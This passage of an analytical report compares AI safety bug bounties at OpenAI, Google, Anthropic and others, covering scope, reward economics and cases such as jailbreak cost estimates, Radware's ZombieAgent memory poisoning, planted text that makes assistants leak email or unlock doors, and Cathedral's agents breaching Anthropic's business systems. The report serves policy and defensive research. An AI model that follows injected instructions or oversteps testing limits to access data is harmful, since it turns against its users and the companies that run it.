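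A winning jailbreak proves that the safeguards can fail on the questions tested, under the test conditions, but not that a novice could have found the method or built anything with the answers.

Testing by outsiders can fill some of the gaps. In July 2026 the research organization FAR.AI estimated what it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the testing. This is compatible with Cisco's finding that no chatbot it tested was fully resistant, because getting some forbidden information out of a model is much easier than getting it to help reliably with an attack.

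A price is more informative than the absence of a winner because it allows comparisons between companies and over time. It is especially useful for OpenAI's models because OpenAI has published neither the hours spent on its biology bounties nor their outcomes, whereas Anthropic's figures let outsiders calculate how little an unclaimed prize might mean. FAR.AI's result for GPT-5.6 Sol is therefore better public evidence about that model's safeguards than OpenAI's offer of $50,000 to anyone who can defeat them.

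## How other AI developers' bounties compare

Google was paying outsiders to report flaws in its AI products more than two years before OpenAI opened the Safety Bug Bounty. It added these flaws to an existing bounty for abuse in 2023, then gave them their own program in October 2025, which it announced in *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025). Anthropic runs a permanent bounty for universal jailbreaks, which OpenAI excludes from its public program.

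| | OpenAI: Safety Bug Bounty | Google: AI program | Anthropic: model safety bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can take part | Public | Public, plus invited events | Accepted applicants |
| Prompt injection | Eligible if outside text hijacks an agent | Eligible if it causes a listed harm, such as data theft | Not part of this program |
| Jailbreaks | Out of scope; private campaigns | Out of scope; feedback inside the product | Eligible if universal |
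| Harmful content | Out of scope | Out of scope; feedback inside the product | Counts only as proof of a universal jailbreak |
| Account abuse | Eligible | Separate abuse program, unless AI is integral to the flaw | Not part of this program |
| Proof required | Works at least half the time, for prompt injection; material harm | A listed effect, such as a change to a victim's data | One method that draws out detailed answers across a set of questions |
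| Top reward | $7,500 | $20,000, or $30,000 with multipliers | $35,000 |

Anthropic pays its top reward, $35,000, for a method that defeats its safeguards on a whole subject, while Google pays its top reward for a single attack that changes one victim's account or data. OpenAI's $7,500 is best compared with Google's figure.

Microsoft, Meta and Amazon also have rules for AI flaws. Piao and colleagues, who examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI companies, quote from all three companies' rules as they stood in August 2025.

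### Google's separate route for abuse

In the March 2025 version of its abuse rules, Google defined an abuse risk as a product feature that can cause unexpected damage when someone uses it in an unexpected way. For example, a spammer could use a document-sharing feature to send invitations to thousands of strangers. The feature works as intended and honest customers need it, so Google would want to limit bulk invitations rather than remove the feature. OpenAI's account category, and much of what it calls agentic risk, concern flaws of this kind.

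Google's abuse program originally handled AI reports too. According to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*, two of Google's security engineering managers admitted that the scope of AI rewards "wasn't always clear". Google now sends a report to its AI program if interaction with a generative AI system is an integral part of the flaw, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. For example, the AI program handles hidden instructions in emails that make Gemini, Google's assistant, delete a user's files, while the abuse program presumably still handles ordinary scripts that defeat sign-up checks. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty would accept both kinds of report.

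A single Google panel reviews every AI report and pays the highest amount available under either the abuse or the security table, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. This is a clear advantage for researchers, because at OpenAI, transferring a report between programs can change how much it pays.

### What Google means by prompt injection

Google pays for many attacks that OpenAI would call prompt injection, so SecurityWeek's report that Google's AI program excludes prompt injections is misleading without an explanation. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives two of Google's own examples of such attacks. In one, an attacker's planted text causes Google Home to unlock a door. In the other, the text causes an assistant to summarize all of someone's email and send the summary to the attacker.

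Google excludes prompt injections in which users override the instructions of the model they are talking to and change only the content of its answer. Longpre and colleagues found that Google divides prompt attacks into four categories and accepts three, directing reports of content violations elsewhere. A researcher who read only that "prompt injections" were excluded might never report an attack that Google accepts.

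Google organizes its list by what happens to the victim. The list includes attacks that change a victim's account or data, leak sensitive information, steal a model's parameters, use paid or restricted features without authorization, or put a convincing phishing page on a Google site. It also includes persistent manipulation of a victim's "AI environment", which is not in OpenAI's announcement.

This last item would matter in a case like ZombieAgent, in which Radware planted an instruction in ChatGPT's memory that affected every later conversation. The lasting change to the assistant could qualify by itself under Google's rules, while OpenAI's would require the researcher to show that the instruction led to a leak or another harmful action. Radware could show both the lasting change and the harm, but someone who had found only a way to plant the instruction would have more trouble qualifying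 under OpenAI's rules.

Google also varies its rewards by product. Reporting an attack that changes a victim's account or data earns up to $20,000 in flagship products, such as Search and the Gemini apps, and up to $15,000 in standard ones, such as the coding agent Jules. Reporting an attack that steals sensitive data earns up to $15,000 in either group and up to $10,000 elsewhere. Google pays more for reports on the products it most wants researchers to examine.

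### Why Google excludes content

Google asks people to report complaints about what its models say through the feedback buttons inside each product. It told researchers that it did not consider a reward program "the right format for addressing content-related issues". It uses the same buttons for reports of jailbreaks and of alignment problems, in which a model pursues something other than what its developers intended.

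OpenAI made a similar choice in 2023, when it directed reports of model behavior to an online form. Kotsovinos and Flynn give a better reason for Google's channel: the feedback button records the model version and the user's context, which Google's safety staff need to diagnose the behavior and retrain the model.

This is a good argument for collecting reports through the product, but not for leaving them unpaid. Google could let a researcher press the button and then claim a reward using a reference number. OpenAI gave a stronger reason not to pay, which is that a bad answer rarely has a discrete fix. The two Google executives seem to agree, since they describe the remedy as "long-term, model-wide safety training".

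### A cutoff or a sliding scale

OpenAI asks whether a prompt injection works at least half the time. Under Google's rules for abuse flaws, as Piao and colleagues describe them, reviewers rated impact and probability separately and had guidance on how to assess each.

If an attack steals a user's documents in one attempt out of ten, a sliding scale lets reviewers pay less for it than for a reliable attack, while a cutoff gives the researcher nothing unless the company makes an exception. A scale fits the risk better, because an attack that works 49 percent of the time is almost as dangerous as one that works 51 percent of the time. OpenAI's cutoff is cruder but usually needs fewer test runs.

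Meta's rules in 2025 were closer to OpenAI's. Meta rejected AI issues that "cannot consistently be reproduced", though the study quotes no percentage. Meta also published reasons for reducing a reward, such as when the attacker gained only limited internal access, or when Meta intentionally lets people collect the exposed material automatically. These reasons help researchers predict the payment, whereas OpenAI's announcement offers little help.

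### Microsoft's severity table

Microsoft publishes a separate table that rates the severity of common flaws in AI systems. Researchers and reviewers can use such a table to see in advance which differences matter. Bugcrowd's general list, which OpenAI used for most initial ratings, did not distinguish between mild and severe prompt injections.

Microsoft also defines the flaws themselves. Adversarial perturbation, for example, is a small change to an input, such as a few altered pixels in a photograph, that makes a model misread it. Microsoft requires the result to be a "deterministic, but highly unexpected output". Taken literally, "deterministic" means the same input must produce the same error every time, which is a stricter test than OpenAI's 50 percent. That is reasonable for an image classifier, which usually gives the same answer to the same picture. It would be a poor standard for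 hijacked agents, because it would exclude most attacks on a chatbot that picks its words partly at random.

A detailed table also needs regular updates. Microsoft changed its AI rules more often than any other company in the study, mostly to revise its evaluation criteria and reward amounts. Researchers benefit from precise rules only if they check the current version before they start.

Amazon took a more conventional approach, listing AI flaws within its existing policy without separate encouragement or instructions. It excluded hallucinations because they had "no clear application security impact" to verify, and described some unwanted output as a matter of responsible use of AI. OpenAI's test of material harm is broader than Amazon's test of security impact, because an agent tricked into sending a resignation letter harms its user even if no security control has failed.

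### Anthropic's split between safety and security

Anthropic separates reports about how its models behave from reports about the security of its systems. Its model safety bounty covers universal jailbreaks, while conventional vulnerabilities go through a form on HackerOne. Anthropic has also said it wants to hear about any safety concern in Claude, so researchers can report concerns the bounty would not pay for.

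This resembles OpenAI's pair of programs, but the companies define "safety" differently. Anthropic's bounty mainly covers ways for a user to get dangerous knowledge out of the model, while OpenAI's public program mainly covers ways for an outsider to turn an agent against its user or for a banned customer to come back. Each bounty leaves out most of what the other covers, so a researcher can infer little about a program's scope from the word "safety".

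A hijacked agent is hard to classify under Anthropic's arrangement because the model's behavior causes the harm, but the result may be a stolen file, which looks like a security breach. A researcher would presumably have to report it to Anthropic as a vulnerability, as researchers had to do at OpenAI before March 2026. OpenAI's new program is clearer here because it explicitly covers the attack and sets a minimum for how reliably it must work.

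The reporting forms differ too. Longpre and colleagues found that Anthropic's HackerOne form let people report anonymously, while Google's form and OpenAI's Bugcrowd form did not. Anonymity could matter to someone whose employer would object to the research, though a company can't easily pay someone whose name it doesn't know. Google required eight or nine fields, Anthropic five and OpenAI four. By the researchers' count, OpenAI's form still covered 11 kinds of information, compared with 12 for Google and 10 for Anthropic, because one open text box can hold several.

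### Open programs and invited ones

Google's program is open to the public, but invited researchers may have earned most of its early AI rewards. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* reports that an invitation-only event in Tokyo in April 2025, its first devoted to AI, produced more than 70 reports and over $400,000 in rewards. Six months later, Google put its total payments for AI flaws at just over $430,000. If that total includes the Tokyo rewards, everyone else had earned about $30,000 at most in about two years. Google may have counted the two figures differently, but they suggest that a few days with invited researchers can produce more than a long period of open submissions.

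Accepting reports from anyone has also become more work. Keverenge (2026) reported in *Google praised AI for finding bugs* that in October 2026 Google temporarily stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its bounty for open-source software. Automated submissions had risen sharply and many were invalid, including some that described bugs an AI had made up. The pause did not apply to Google's AI bounty, but bounties for AI flaws could have the same problem.

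Anthropic avoids many untested claims by approving applicants before they start. OpenAI relies on requiring attacks to be repeatable, which does less to stop someone from submitting hundreds of such claims at once.

### What 264 companies accept

Piao and colleagues did the broadest study of how the industry treats such reports. They chose the 264 companies from product lists by Gartner, a market research firm, and collected every disclosure policy they could find. They classified the policies up to August 2025, seven months before the Safety Bug Bounty opened.

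Ninety-six of the companies, or 36 percent, had no public channel for reporting a vulnerability. Another 40 percent ran a bounty, and 16 percent accepted reports without paying. The remaining 21 companies offered little more than a contact address. Only 48 companies, or 18 percent, mentioned AI risks in their policies. Among companies that build their own models, about half mentioned AI, and only 8 percent had no channel.

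The study then counted how often policies put each kind of AI flaw in or out of scope. These are some of the results:

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Actions beyond a user's authorization | 8 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model through its outputs) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
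| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The study's introduction gives 17 percent for hallucination, but the counts match the 14 percent given in the body. The 17 percent may come from dividing one by six, which leaves the single acceptance out of the total. For harmful output, the counts match the introduction's 45 percent rather than the body's 42 percent. The study also reports that 48 companies mentioned AI, but it classes 46 as addressing AI flaws constructively and seven as refusing them outright, which makes 53.

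None of these discrepancies changes the pattern, but the small numbers limit what the percentages can show. One more company accepting jailbreaks would raise that share from 27 to 36 percent, and the 71 percent for prompt injection is based on only 14 mentions. Only ten of the 264 companies, about 4 percent, accepted such reports, so most had not told researchers whether they wanted them.

A company may act on a report of an AI flaw even if its policy doesn't mention such flaws. The coding tool Cursor's policy didn't, but the company still fixed a prompt injection that let an attacker run code through its agent. Bugcrowd and HackerOne have also added AI flaws to the categories researchers can select, even where a company's own rules don't mention them. But researchers can't know beforehand whether the company will accept the report.

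Companies were most willing to accept reports of a flaw when their rules described it by its effect, such as access to someone else's data, and less willing when the rules named a technique or a kind of bad answer. This may be because engineers already know how to judge a data leak, whatever caused it. Self-interest probably plays a part too, since model extraction threatens a company's own property and was in scope in nine out of ten cases. OpenAI's program fits both explanations because it emphasizes hijacked agents that leak data and has a category for the company's proprietary information.

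Eight companies cited a lack of demonstrable impact as a reason for refusing, seven said the model was behaving as expected, and five said the problem could not be reproduced. Only two, including OpenAI, said they could not fix it. OpenAI's 2026 rules require researchers to show material harm and repeat the attack, which answers the most common objections.

### Harms that the rules leave out

The study also compared the policies with about 320 publicly reported incidents involving companies in the sample. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26 percent of these incidents, and misinformation another 15 percent. But only 5 percent of the companies accepted reports about such content. Most policies focused on technical attacks.

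The incidents came from a public database that relies heavily on news coverage. Journalists notice a chatbot spreading a false story more easily than a leak that a company quietly fixes, so the real proportions may be quite different. OpenAI accounted for about a fifth of the references to companies, which probably reflects how many people use and write about ChatGPT as well as how it behaves.

Even so, the gap is large, and the Safety Bug Bounty does little to close it. If ChatGPT falsely describes someone as a criminal, that person is harmed, but OpenAI would probably reject a report about it because the program excludes general content problems. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies at least track such cases through dedicated safety channels and share data that outside researchers can study, though they do not argue that bounties should cover them.

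### Where OpenAI's program would fit

The study sorts companies into three profiles:

- Proactive companies (46) tell researchers how to report AI flaws.
- Silent companies (115) have a reporting channel but no rules specific to AI.
- Restrictive companies (103) refuse AI reports or have no channel at all.

It placed OpenAI among the proactive companies, but in a group of eight labelled "back-channel". These companies did not pay for AI issues and directed reports of them to a form or an email address. The label fits the feedback form in OpenAI's 2024 rules but does not reflect the exception for prompts with a verifiable effect on security.

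The 2026 program would move OpenAI into the group of nine "active supporters", which included Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic. Companies in this group invite AI reports, say which products researchers may test, and describe the flaws they will pay for. Five of the nine had a dedicated channel for AI flaws, and three asked researchers to suggest a fix, as OpenAI now does. Excluding jailbreaks would not disqualify OpenAI, because active supporters also exclude some flaws.

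OpenAI would still be one of the less helpful active supporters. Four in that group published severity ratings specific to AI and five provided testing guides, but OpenAI's announcement includes neither.

OpenAI's rewards are less typical. The study found 33 bounties with public reward information for AI flaws. Twenty used the same scale for AI and conventional flaws, nine paid more for AI flaws than for most conventional flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. The Safety Bug Bounty resembles those four because its maximum reward is far below that of OpenAI's security program. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI sends some AI flaws with security consequences to the better-paying security program.

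The study's dates for companies' rule changes may not all be reliable. It lists Asana, which makes project-management software, as accepting reports of prompt injection in 2020, and gives the month as March in one place and June in another. Both dates are surprising because the term only came into use in September 2022. The broader trend is more believable. Seven companies updated their AI rules in 2023 and at least twenty did in 2024, so OpenAI's change in 2026 came after many others had changed theirs.

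### The dispute between Anthropic and Cathedral

Even when a bounty has detailed rules, people can disagree about whether a researcher followed them. In October 2026 Cathedral, a security startup founded by former members of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency, told Anthropic that Cathedral researchers had gotten into Anthropic's internal systems. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026) summarizes a Washington Post report based on a draft of Cathedral's findings.

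Cathedral ran AI agents under Anthropic's bug bounty program and found a way in within 12 hours. The agents exploited weaknesses in commercial software that Anthropic and other companies use for administration and sales. They reached meeting records, salary and job offer details, and Slack conversations about advanced AI models, among other data.

Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered limited parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems. These held some business contacts and basic account records, but Anthropic said the researchers did not reach customers' conversations with its models, its AI systems' code or the models' weights. According to Anthropic, Cathedral had first tried for several days to break into Anthropic's own software and failed. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the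 company's monitoring "flagged some of Cathedral's activity before they reported it". Anthropic cut off the access the same day.

The two timelines are compatible if Cathedral counted its 12 hours from when the agents turned to the outside software. The companies do disagree about Cathedral's conduct and the significance of its findings. Anthropic accused Cathedral of not fully following the bounty's rules, failing to disclose everything it had done inside the systems, and exaggerating the implications for national security. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to an absolute minimum, in line with good research practice. Its draft called the findings a wake-up call for American companies, because weaknesses in ordinary business software had been enough to endanger one of the most advanced companies among them.

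Both had something to gain from their version. Cathedral sells AI security tools to companies and the government, and a famous victim helps it advertise them. Anthropic had reason to make the intrusion look small. Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the draft at the newspaper's request and concluded that the researchers had found a significant problem. He said the risk from connected outside software is common and difficult to manage, but that Anthropic could have done better.

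That supports Cathedral's view that the flaw is important, which Anthropic's confirmation also makes hard to deny. It does not show whether Cathedral broke the rules, because a researcher can find a serious flaw while breaking them. Judging this would require the exact terms and a full record of what the agents opened.

In such a case, it is hard to decide how much data a researcher may look at. Researchers can better show that a flaw is serious if it reveals salaries and private conversations as well as a list of meetings. But each additional file they open exposes more people, and the company may think the first was proof enough. Cathedral's argument about keeping access to a minimum would carry little weight under OpenAI's rule that researchers must stop as soon as they come across other people's data.

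A developer's permission to test doesn't extend to a supplier's product. Criminals ignore that limit, so a bounty that excludes suppliers' products may miss the easiest way in. Quinn notes that Google and Microsoft have extended their programs to third-party open-source code that affects their cloud services. Such code is easier to cover than a rented product, because anyone can test a copy on their own computer.

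Agents make these limits harder to follow. A person who opens a folder of salaries can recognize it and close it, but an agent told to find a way in may copy the contents before anyone has read them. A researcher who uses agents therefore needs to build the bounty's limits into the agents' instructions and permissions, and to keep a complete log in case the company disputes what happened.

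## What the program pays and whom that attracts

According to SecurityWeek, OpenAI pays up to $7,500 for a report to the Safety Bug Bounty, at its discretion, and reserves the maximum for severe, consistently reproducible flaws reported with clear recommended mitigations. The minimum is $250, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, the forum post that criticized the 50 percent requirement.

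OpenAI gave no amounts in its launch post, which probably helped wrong figures spread. Gend's *OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty*, for example, repeats a figure of $100,000 for critical findings, but that was the maximum in OpenAI's security program at the time. Amounts from other programs don't apply to the Safety Bug Bounty either. The security program originally paid up to $20,000, which is also Google's top reward for AI flaws before multipliers. Anthropic offered $25,000 for universal jailbreaks in 2025, as did OpenAI in its first biology bounties.

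### What OpenAI has paid so far

According to Quinn, Bugcrowd showed two rewarded reports in the safety program a few days after launch, with an average payment of $500. The security program had 417 rewarded reports by then. The forum post has a later count for the safety program, from about June 1, 2026.

| Program | Date | Reports rewarded | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | First day, April 2023 | 14 | $1,287.50 |
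| Security | Late March 2026 | 417 | $590.95 over three months |
| Safety | Late March 2026 | 2 | $500 |
| Safety | About June 1, 2026 | 6 | $250 over three months |

If the $500 average covered both early reports and the next four each earned the minimum, OpenAI had paid about $2,000 by June. Pringle's first-day figures for the security program work out to about $18,000. The comparison is a little unfair to the safety program because in 2023 researchers could search a popular product whose flaws no earlier bounty had paid for. By March 2026, the security program was already accepting prompt injections that leaked user data.

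The June average also suggests that OpenAI was already paying for reports before the program's public launch. If OpenAI never pays less than $250, an average of $250 means that nobody received more in those three months. But at least one of the two early reports must have earned $500 or more. That payment had dropped out of the three-month average by about June 1, so OpenAI probably made it around the beginning of March or earlier. The forum post also dates the program's start to July 2025. Both the average and the start date support heise online's report of an earlier, invitation-only phase, though the inference from the average depends on the post's exact date and on how Bugcrowd calculates its averages.

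The post gives three possible reasons for the low count and calls the first the most likely: OpenAI's systems may already be robust, too few people may know about the program, or OpenAI may be interpreting its rules narrowly to save money. Robustness can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out after the post, still failed in 27 percent of Gray Swan's prompt injection scenarios. But many of those attacks may have worked less than half the time, and OpenAI would have sent some of the more reliable ones to the security program. The count also doesn't show how many reports OpenAI rejected. Six rewards from ten submissions would suggest that few people had tried, while six from a thousand would suggest many poor reports or very strict reviewers.

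### How the security program's rewards grew

The security program's maximum has risen twice since 2023:

| Date | Maximum base reward | Other terms |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $20,000 | Minimum of $200 |
| March 2025 | $100,000 | Extra bonuses during limited promotions |
| November 2026 | $100,000 for exceptional critical flaws | Up to $30,000 for other critical flaws in core products; up to $172,000 in total with bonuses |

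OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) reserved the $100,000 maximum for "exceptional and differentiated critical findings". Most researchers earn far less, and OpenAI's 2024 rules listed an ordinary range of $200 to $6,500 per flaw and a $20,000 maximum.

The average of $590.95 shows that large payments were rare even after the increase. OpenAI rewarded about 200 security reports in the year before March 2026, or roughly 50 every three months. Fifty payments at that average total about $29,500. If the other 49 were at least $200 each, the largest was at most about $19,700. So probably nobody earned even the old maximum in the months before the Safety Bug Bounty opened. The two programs paid about the same for an ordinary report but differed greatly in what an exceptional one could earn.

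Pogorelec reports that the November 2026 changes also raised the standard rewards, with the midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupling on average. OpenAI also added a multiplier for high-quality reports, a five-tier loyalty program, and temporary bonus pools for people who test new features. It applied the new ranges to reports it had not yet paid for, and promised to pay the difference on rewards from the previous 30 days.

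Pogorelec describes all this as an increase in security bounties and does not mention the Safety Bug Bounty, so its $7,500 maximum probably still applies, though this is unconfirmed. If it does, reporting a critical flaw in ChatGPT can now earn four times as much as reporting the most serious safety flaw, before any bonuses.

That difference may influence what researchers look for. Someone who can get an agent to leak a mailbox may qualify for the security program, while someone who can get it to send a resignation letter probably has to use the safety program, even though losing a job might hurt the victim more than having some emails leaked. Researchers who care about money therefore have a reason to concentrate on leaks, or to describe an ambiguous flaw as one. OpenAI can transfer a misleadingly described report to the right program, but flaws that researchers don't look for may go unreported.

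### A researcher's choice

A simple model shows who can expect to profit from the program. If p is the chance of getting paid, R is the average payment when OpenAI does pay, and c is the cost of the work, then

expected gain = p × R − c.

Suppose a freelance researcher is deciding whether to spend 20 hours looking for a way to hijack an agent. The numbers below are assumptions for illustration:

- The researcher values an hour of work at $40, so c is $800.
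- OpenAI would accept the report 60 percent of the time if nobody else had submitted the same flaw.
- There is a 25 percent chance that somebody has, which reduces p to 45 percent.
- Nineteen out of 20 accepted reports earn $500. The other one describes a severe flaw, for which a generous program would pay $30,000.

| Situation | p | R | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generous program, no duplicates | 60% | $1,975 | $385 |
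| Generous program, with duplicates | 45% | $1,975 | $89 |
| Maximum of $7,500 | 45% | $850 | −$418 |
| Company pays only $2,500 for the severe flaw | 45% | $600 | −$530 |
| Company pays the $250 minimum for everything | 45% | $250 | −$688 |

Duplicates waste researchers' effort because they usually learn that a report is a duplicate only after doing the work. In this case, the $7,500 maximum reduces their expected earnings more than duplicates do. It affects only one accepted report in 20 but cuts the average payment by more than half, because most of a generous program's value comes from the small chance of a very large reward.

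If OpenAI uses its discretion to pay less than the maximum, the expected payment falls. That discretion also makes R hard to estimate in advance. A researcher who depends on bounties for rent may avoid a program with unpredictable payments even if the average payment is acceptable.

A low maximum also gives researchers less reason to improve an attack. Suppose the researcher has one that works 30 percent of the time and has a 20 percent chance of being accepted. Ten more hours of work, costing $400, would make it reliable and raise the chance of acceptance to 80 percent. After allowing for duplicates, the chance of payment rises by 45 percentage points. That increase is worth about $889 in the generous program but only $383 with the $7,500 maximum, slightly less than the $400 cost. OpenAI asks for reliable attacks, but under these assumptions it doesn't pay enough to justify the extra work.

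### Who still has a reason to take part

With the $7,500 maximum, the researcher in this example breaks even at about nine and a half hours of work. If every reward were $250, the break-even point would be less than three hours. Few people could plan, test and document a new attack on an agent in that time.

The calculation is different for someone who has already found a flaw. Writing it up might take two hours, or $80 worth of time. With a 45 percent chance of receiving $250, the expected payment is $112.50, so reporting is still worthwhile. The program may therefore be better at collecting flaws people have already found than at getting them to search for new ones. This has some value because, as the forum post points out, users may discover safety flaws unintentionally. For example, a user whose agent followed an unfamiliar prompt injection could report the injected text.

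People also value their time differently. For a student who values an hour at $10, the same 20 hours are worth only $200, and the student could expect to gain about $183. The program may attract skilled people in low-wage countries who would find it unprofitable if they lived in San Francisco.

Salaried researchers have incentives besides the reward. Radware and Check Point sell security products, and a published attack on ChatGPT is good advertising for both. A $7,500 reward is small compared with what such a company pays its staff, and it may care more about when OpenAI will let it publish. Academics also need publications, and a university or a grant usually pays for their time.

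OpenAI also gives grants. When it raised the security program's maximum reward, it reported that by March 2025 its Cybersecurity Grant Program had reviewed over a thousand applications and funded 28 projects. One of the grant program's priorities for new applications was making agents more resistant to sophisticated attacks. It also offered small grants as credits for using OpenAI's models. A grant pays for the search even if the researcher finds nothing, so it suits long or uncertain projects much better than a bounty does. But OpenAI funded fewer than 3 percent of those applications, and applying takes time.

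Experienced freelancers who could earn more elsewhere have the least reason to take part, and they are also the most likely to find the severe, reliable attacks that OpenAI most wants to hear about. Some will report flaws to the program anyway, out of curiosity or concern for users, but OpenAI is relying on their goodwill.

### Do higher rewards bring better reports?

The best evidence comes from *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, the 2025 study of Google's internal data. Google raised its rewards in July 2024, by up to 200 percent for the most serious flaws, and then received more high-value reports. The higher rewards led experienced researchers to shift their attention to those flaws and also attracted skilled newcomers.

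This supports the model's prediction that people respond to the top of the range, but the evidence is a before-and-after comparison at one company, so other changes at the time could have contributed. Most of Google's bounty also concerned conventional vulnerabilities. A web security expert attracted by a higher reward can switch to a different part of Google's software within a week, but learning to hijack agents may take longer.

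OpenAI's own counts fit the same pattern. Abdullahi writes in *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* that the company had rewarded 209 security reports by March 2025, which is about nine a month since the program opened. Over the next year, when the maximum payout was five times as high, it rewarded about 17 a month.

The higher maximum may have caused some of that increase, but the counts aren't enough to tell how much. OpenAI already had more than 400 million weekly users in March 2025, and over the following year it released new agents and a browser, which gave researchers much more to test. AI tools for finding flaws also improved. The counts don't measure the quality of the accepted reports, but the average payment of $590.95 in early 2026 was less than half the average on the program's first day, which suggests many of the additional reports described minor flaws.

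This evidence suggests that a higher maximum payout would bring the Safety Bug Bounty more reports of serious flaws. It would probably bring more bad reports too, especially now that AI can write them.

### Cheaper discovery

Hacktron's break-in at OpenAI shows how much AI can help a small team. Kanchwala (2026), in *Indian Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude To Breach OpenAI Systems*, names the researchers as Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini. They used Claude models to combine two flaws. To prove they had reached OpenAI's internal code, they had Codex open a pull request, a proposed change to that code. The models cost them less than $3,000, and OpenAI paid them $6,500.

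That leaves at least $3,500 for three people's work. At $40 an hour, they would break even at about 88 hours in total, or 29 each. This is not much for access to the internal code of a leading AI company, though a startup that sells security services also benefits from the publicity. The reward equals the top of the ordinary range in OpenAI's 2024 rules. The team seems to have missed the November increase, because Kanchwala reported the payment in September and OpenAI topped up only rewards from the 30 days before its announcement.

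OpenAI paid even though the researchers had used a competitor's models, so it evidently didn't consider Bugcrowd's limits on AI tools a reason to refuse.

The flaws were mostly conventional, but AI can also help people look for prompt injections. A model can write a hundred versions of a hostile email, try each one on a test account and record which ones work. This makes the 50 percent requirement easier to meet, because repeating an attack takes computing time rather than an evening of someone's work.

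Cheaper searching doesn't necessarily make researchers better off, because their competitors can search cheaply too. Suppose AI reduces the cost in the earlier example from $800 to $200. With the $7,500 maximum, the researcher's expected loss of $418 becomes an expected gain of about $183. But if many people use similar models to search the same products, they will often find the same flaws. If the chance of a duplicate rises from 25 to 75 percent, the researcher can expect to lose about $73.

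OpenAI is one of those competitors. According to Pogorelec, its GPT-Red model searches for prompt injections, and in what OpenAI calls its Defense Factory, engineers use the company's models to find and reproduce vulnerabilities and test fixes. A report can be a duplicate if OpenAI is already tracking the problem, so outsiders will do better to look for flaws that its models tend to miss.

### Floods of weak reports

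AI also makes it cheap to submit a report without doing the research. In the model, a report is worth submitting if the chance of payment is greater than c/R. If a chatbot can produce a convincing report for $2 and the minimum reward is $250, the sender breaks even if 0.8 percent of the reports are paid.

If someone sends 100 such reports and one happens to describe a real flaw, the sender spends $200 and earns $250, for a profit of $50. If a reviewer whose time costs $60 an hour needs 30 minutes for each report, the company spends $3,000 on review. In total, it pays $3,250 for a flaw that it valued at $250. Everyone else's reports also have to wait while the reviewer spends 50 hours on these.

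Reports about agents are harder to check because a reviewer may need hours to run one attack enough times to measure its success rate. A sender can easily invent a rate of eight in ten, so the 50 percent requirement deters false reports only if someone checks.

According to Hale (2026), GitHub reorganized its bug bounty into one public program and one private one in July 2026, after a flood of AI-generated reports (*GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). Antipov (2026) reports that payments fell by half from July 27, and that rewards of $30,000 are still possible but no longer for everyone (*Найдёте уязвимость — получите вдвое меньше. GitHub меняет правила игры с 27 июля*). Presumably the higher rewards are now for researchers in the private program.

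Lower public rewards are a crude defense. Halving a reward doubles the success rate a sender needs to break even. For someone whose reports cost $2 each, that rate rises from 0.8 to 1.6 percent, which a slightly better chatbot might achieve. A careful researcher who already succeeds 45 percent of the time has much less room to improve. The private program probably does more good, because GitHub can admit people whose earlier work it trusts and review their reports without searching through a public queue.

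GitHub's announcement, *Next chapter* (Cassell, 2026), presents the change as a way to give researchers a better experience. That may well be true for researchers in the private program, but talented newcomers now have to prove themselves while being paid half the previous rate.

Google responded more drastically to the same problem by pausing product vulnerability reports in its open-source bounty. Garland (2026), in *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem*, reports that large technology companies find it harder to identify real vulnerabilities among poorly researched reports. A pause stops all of those reports, but it also stops good ones.

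OpenAI has raised rewards in its security program and made part of the increase depend on quality. It pays a multiplier for good reports and larger bonuses to loyal researchers, which mostly rewards careful work and does little for someone who sends 100 bad reports. The Safety Bug Bounty has a simpler version of this, since only a reliable report with clear mitigations can earn $7,500. Adding a loyalty program would give safety researchers another reason to return.

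Automated testing could reduce the work of reviewing reports. The forum post suggests having language models grade submissions so that companies can keep their programs open to the public. Models that only read reports might overrate confident writing, as some human reviewers do. Having software run each attack on a test account and count the successes would be more reliable. OpenAI is well placed to do this because it already uses models to reproduce vulnerabilities. Staff would then need to read only the reports whose attacks worked.

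OpenAI is also working more closely with selected outsiders. On November 2, 2026, it announced that researchers from Cathedral would join its next internal security sprint and use its models to test its defenses. Only weeks earlier, Cathedral had a dispute with Anthropic over the rules of Anthropic's bounty. Such disputes should be less likely in a sprint, because the company can agree in advance on what the researchers may open and supervise them as they work.

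Private programs, loyalty tiers and sprints all favor people with a record of finding flaws. Many of the safety researchers OpenAI hopes to attract have never submitted a security report. To give them a way in, the forum post proposes a test environment without sensitive data, where applicants would sign a nondisclosure agreement, try to break a model and explain their strategy. OpenAI could use the Safety Bug Bounty similarly, by inviting people who submit good reports to its better-paid private programs. The chance of an invitation might make a $250 report worth much more to a newcomer than the reward itself.

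## What the public and other companies learn from reports

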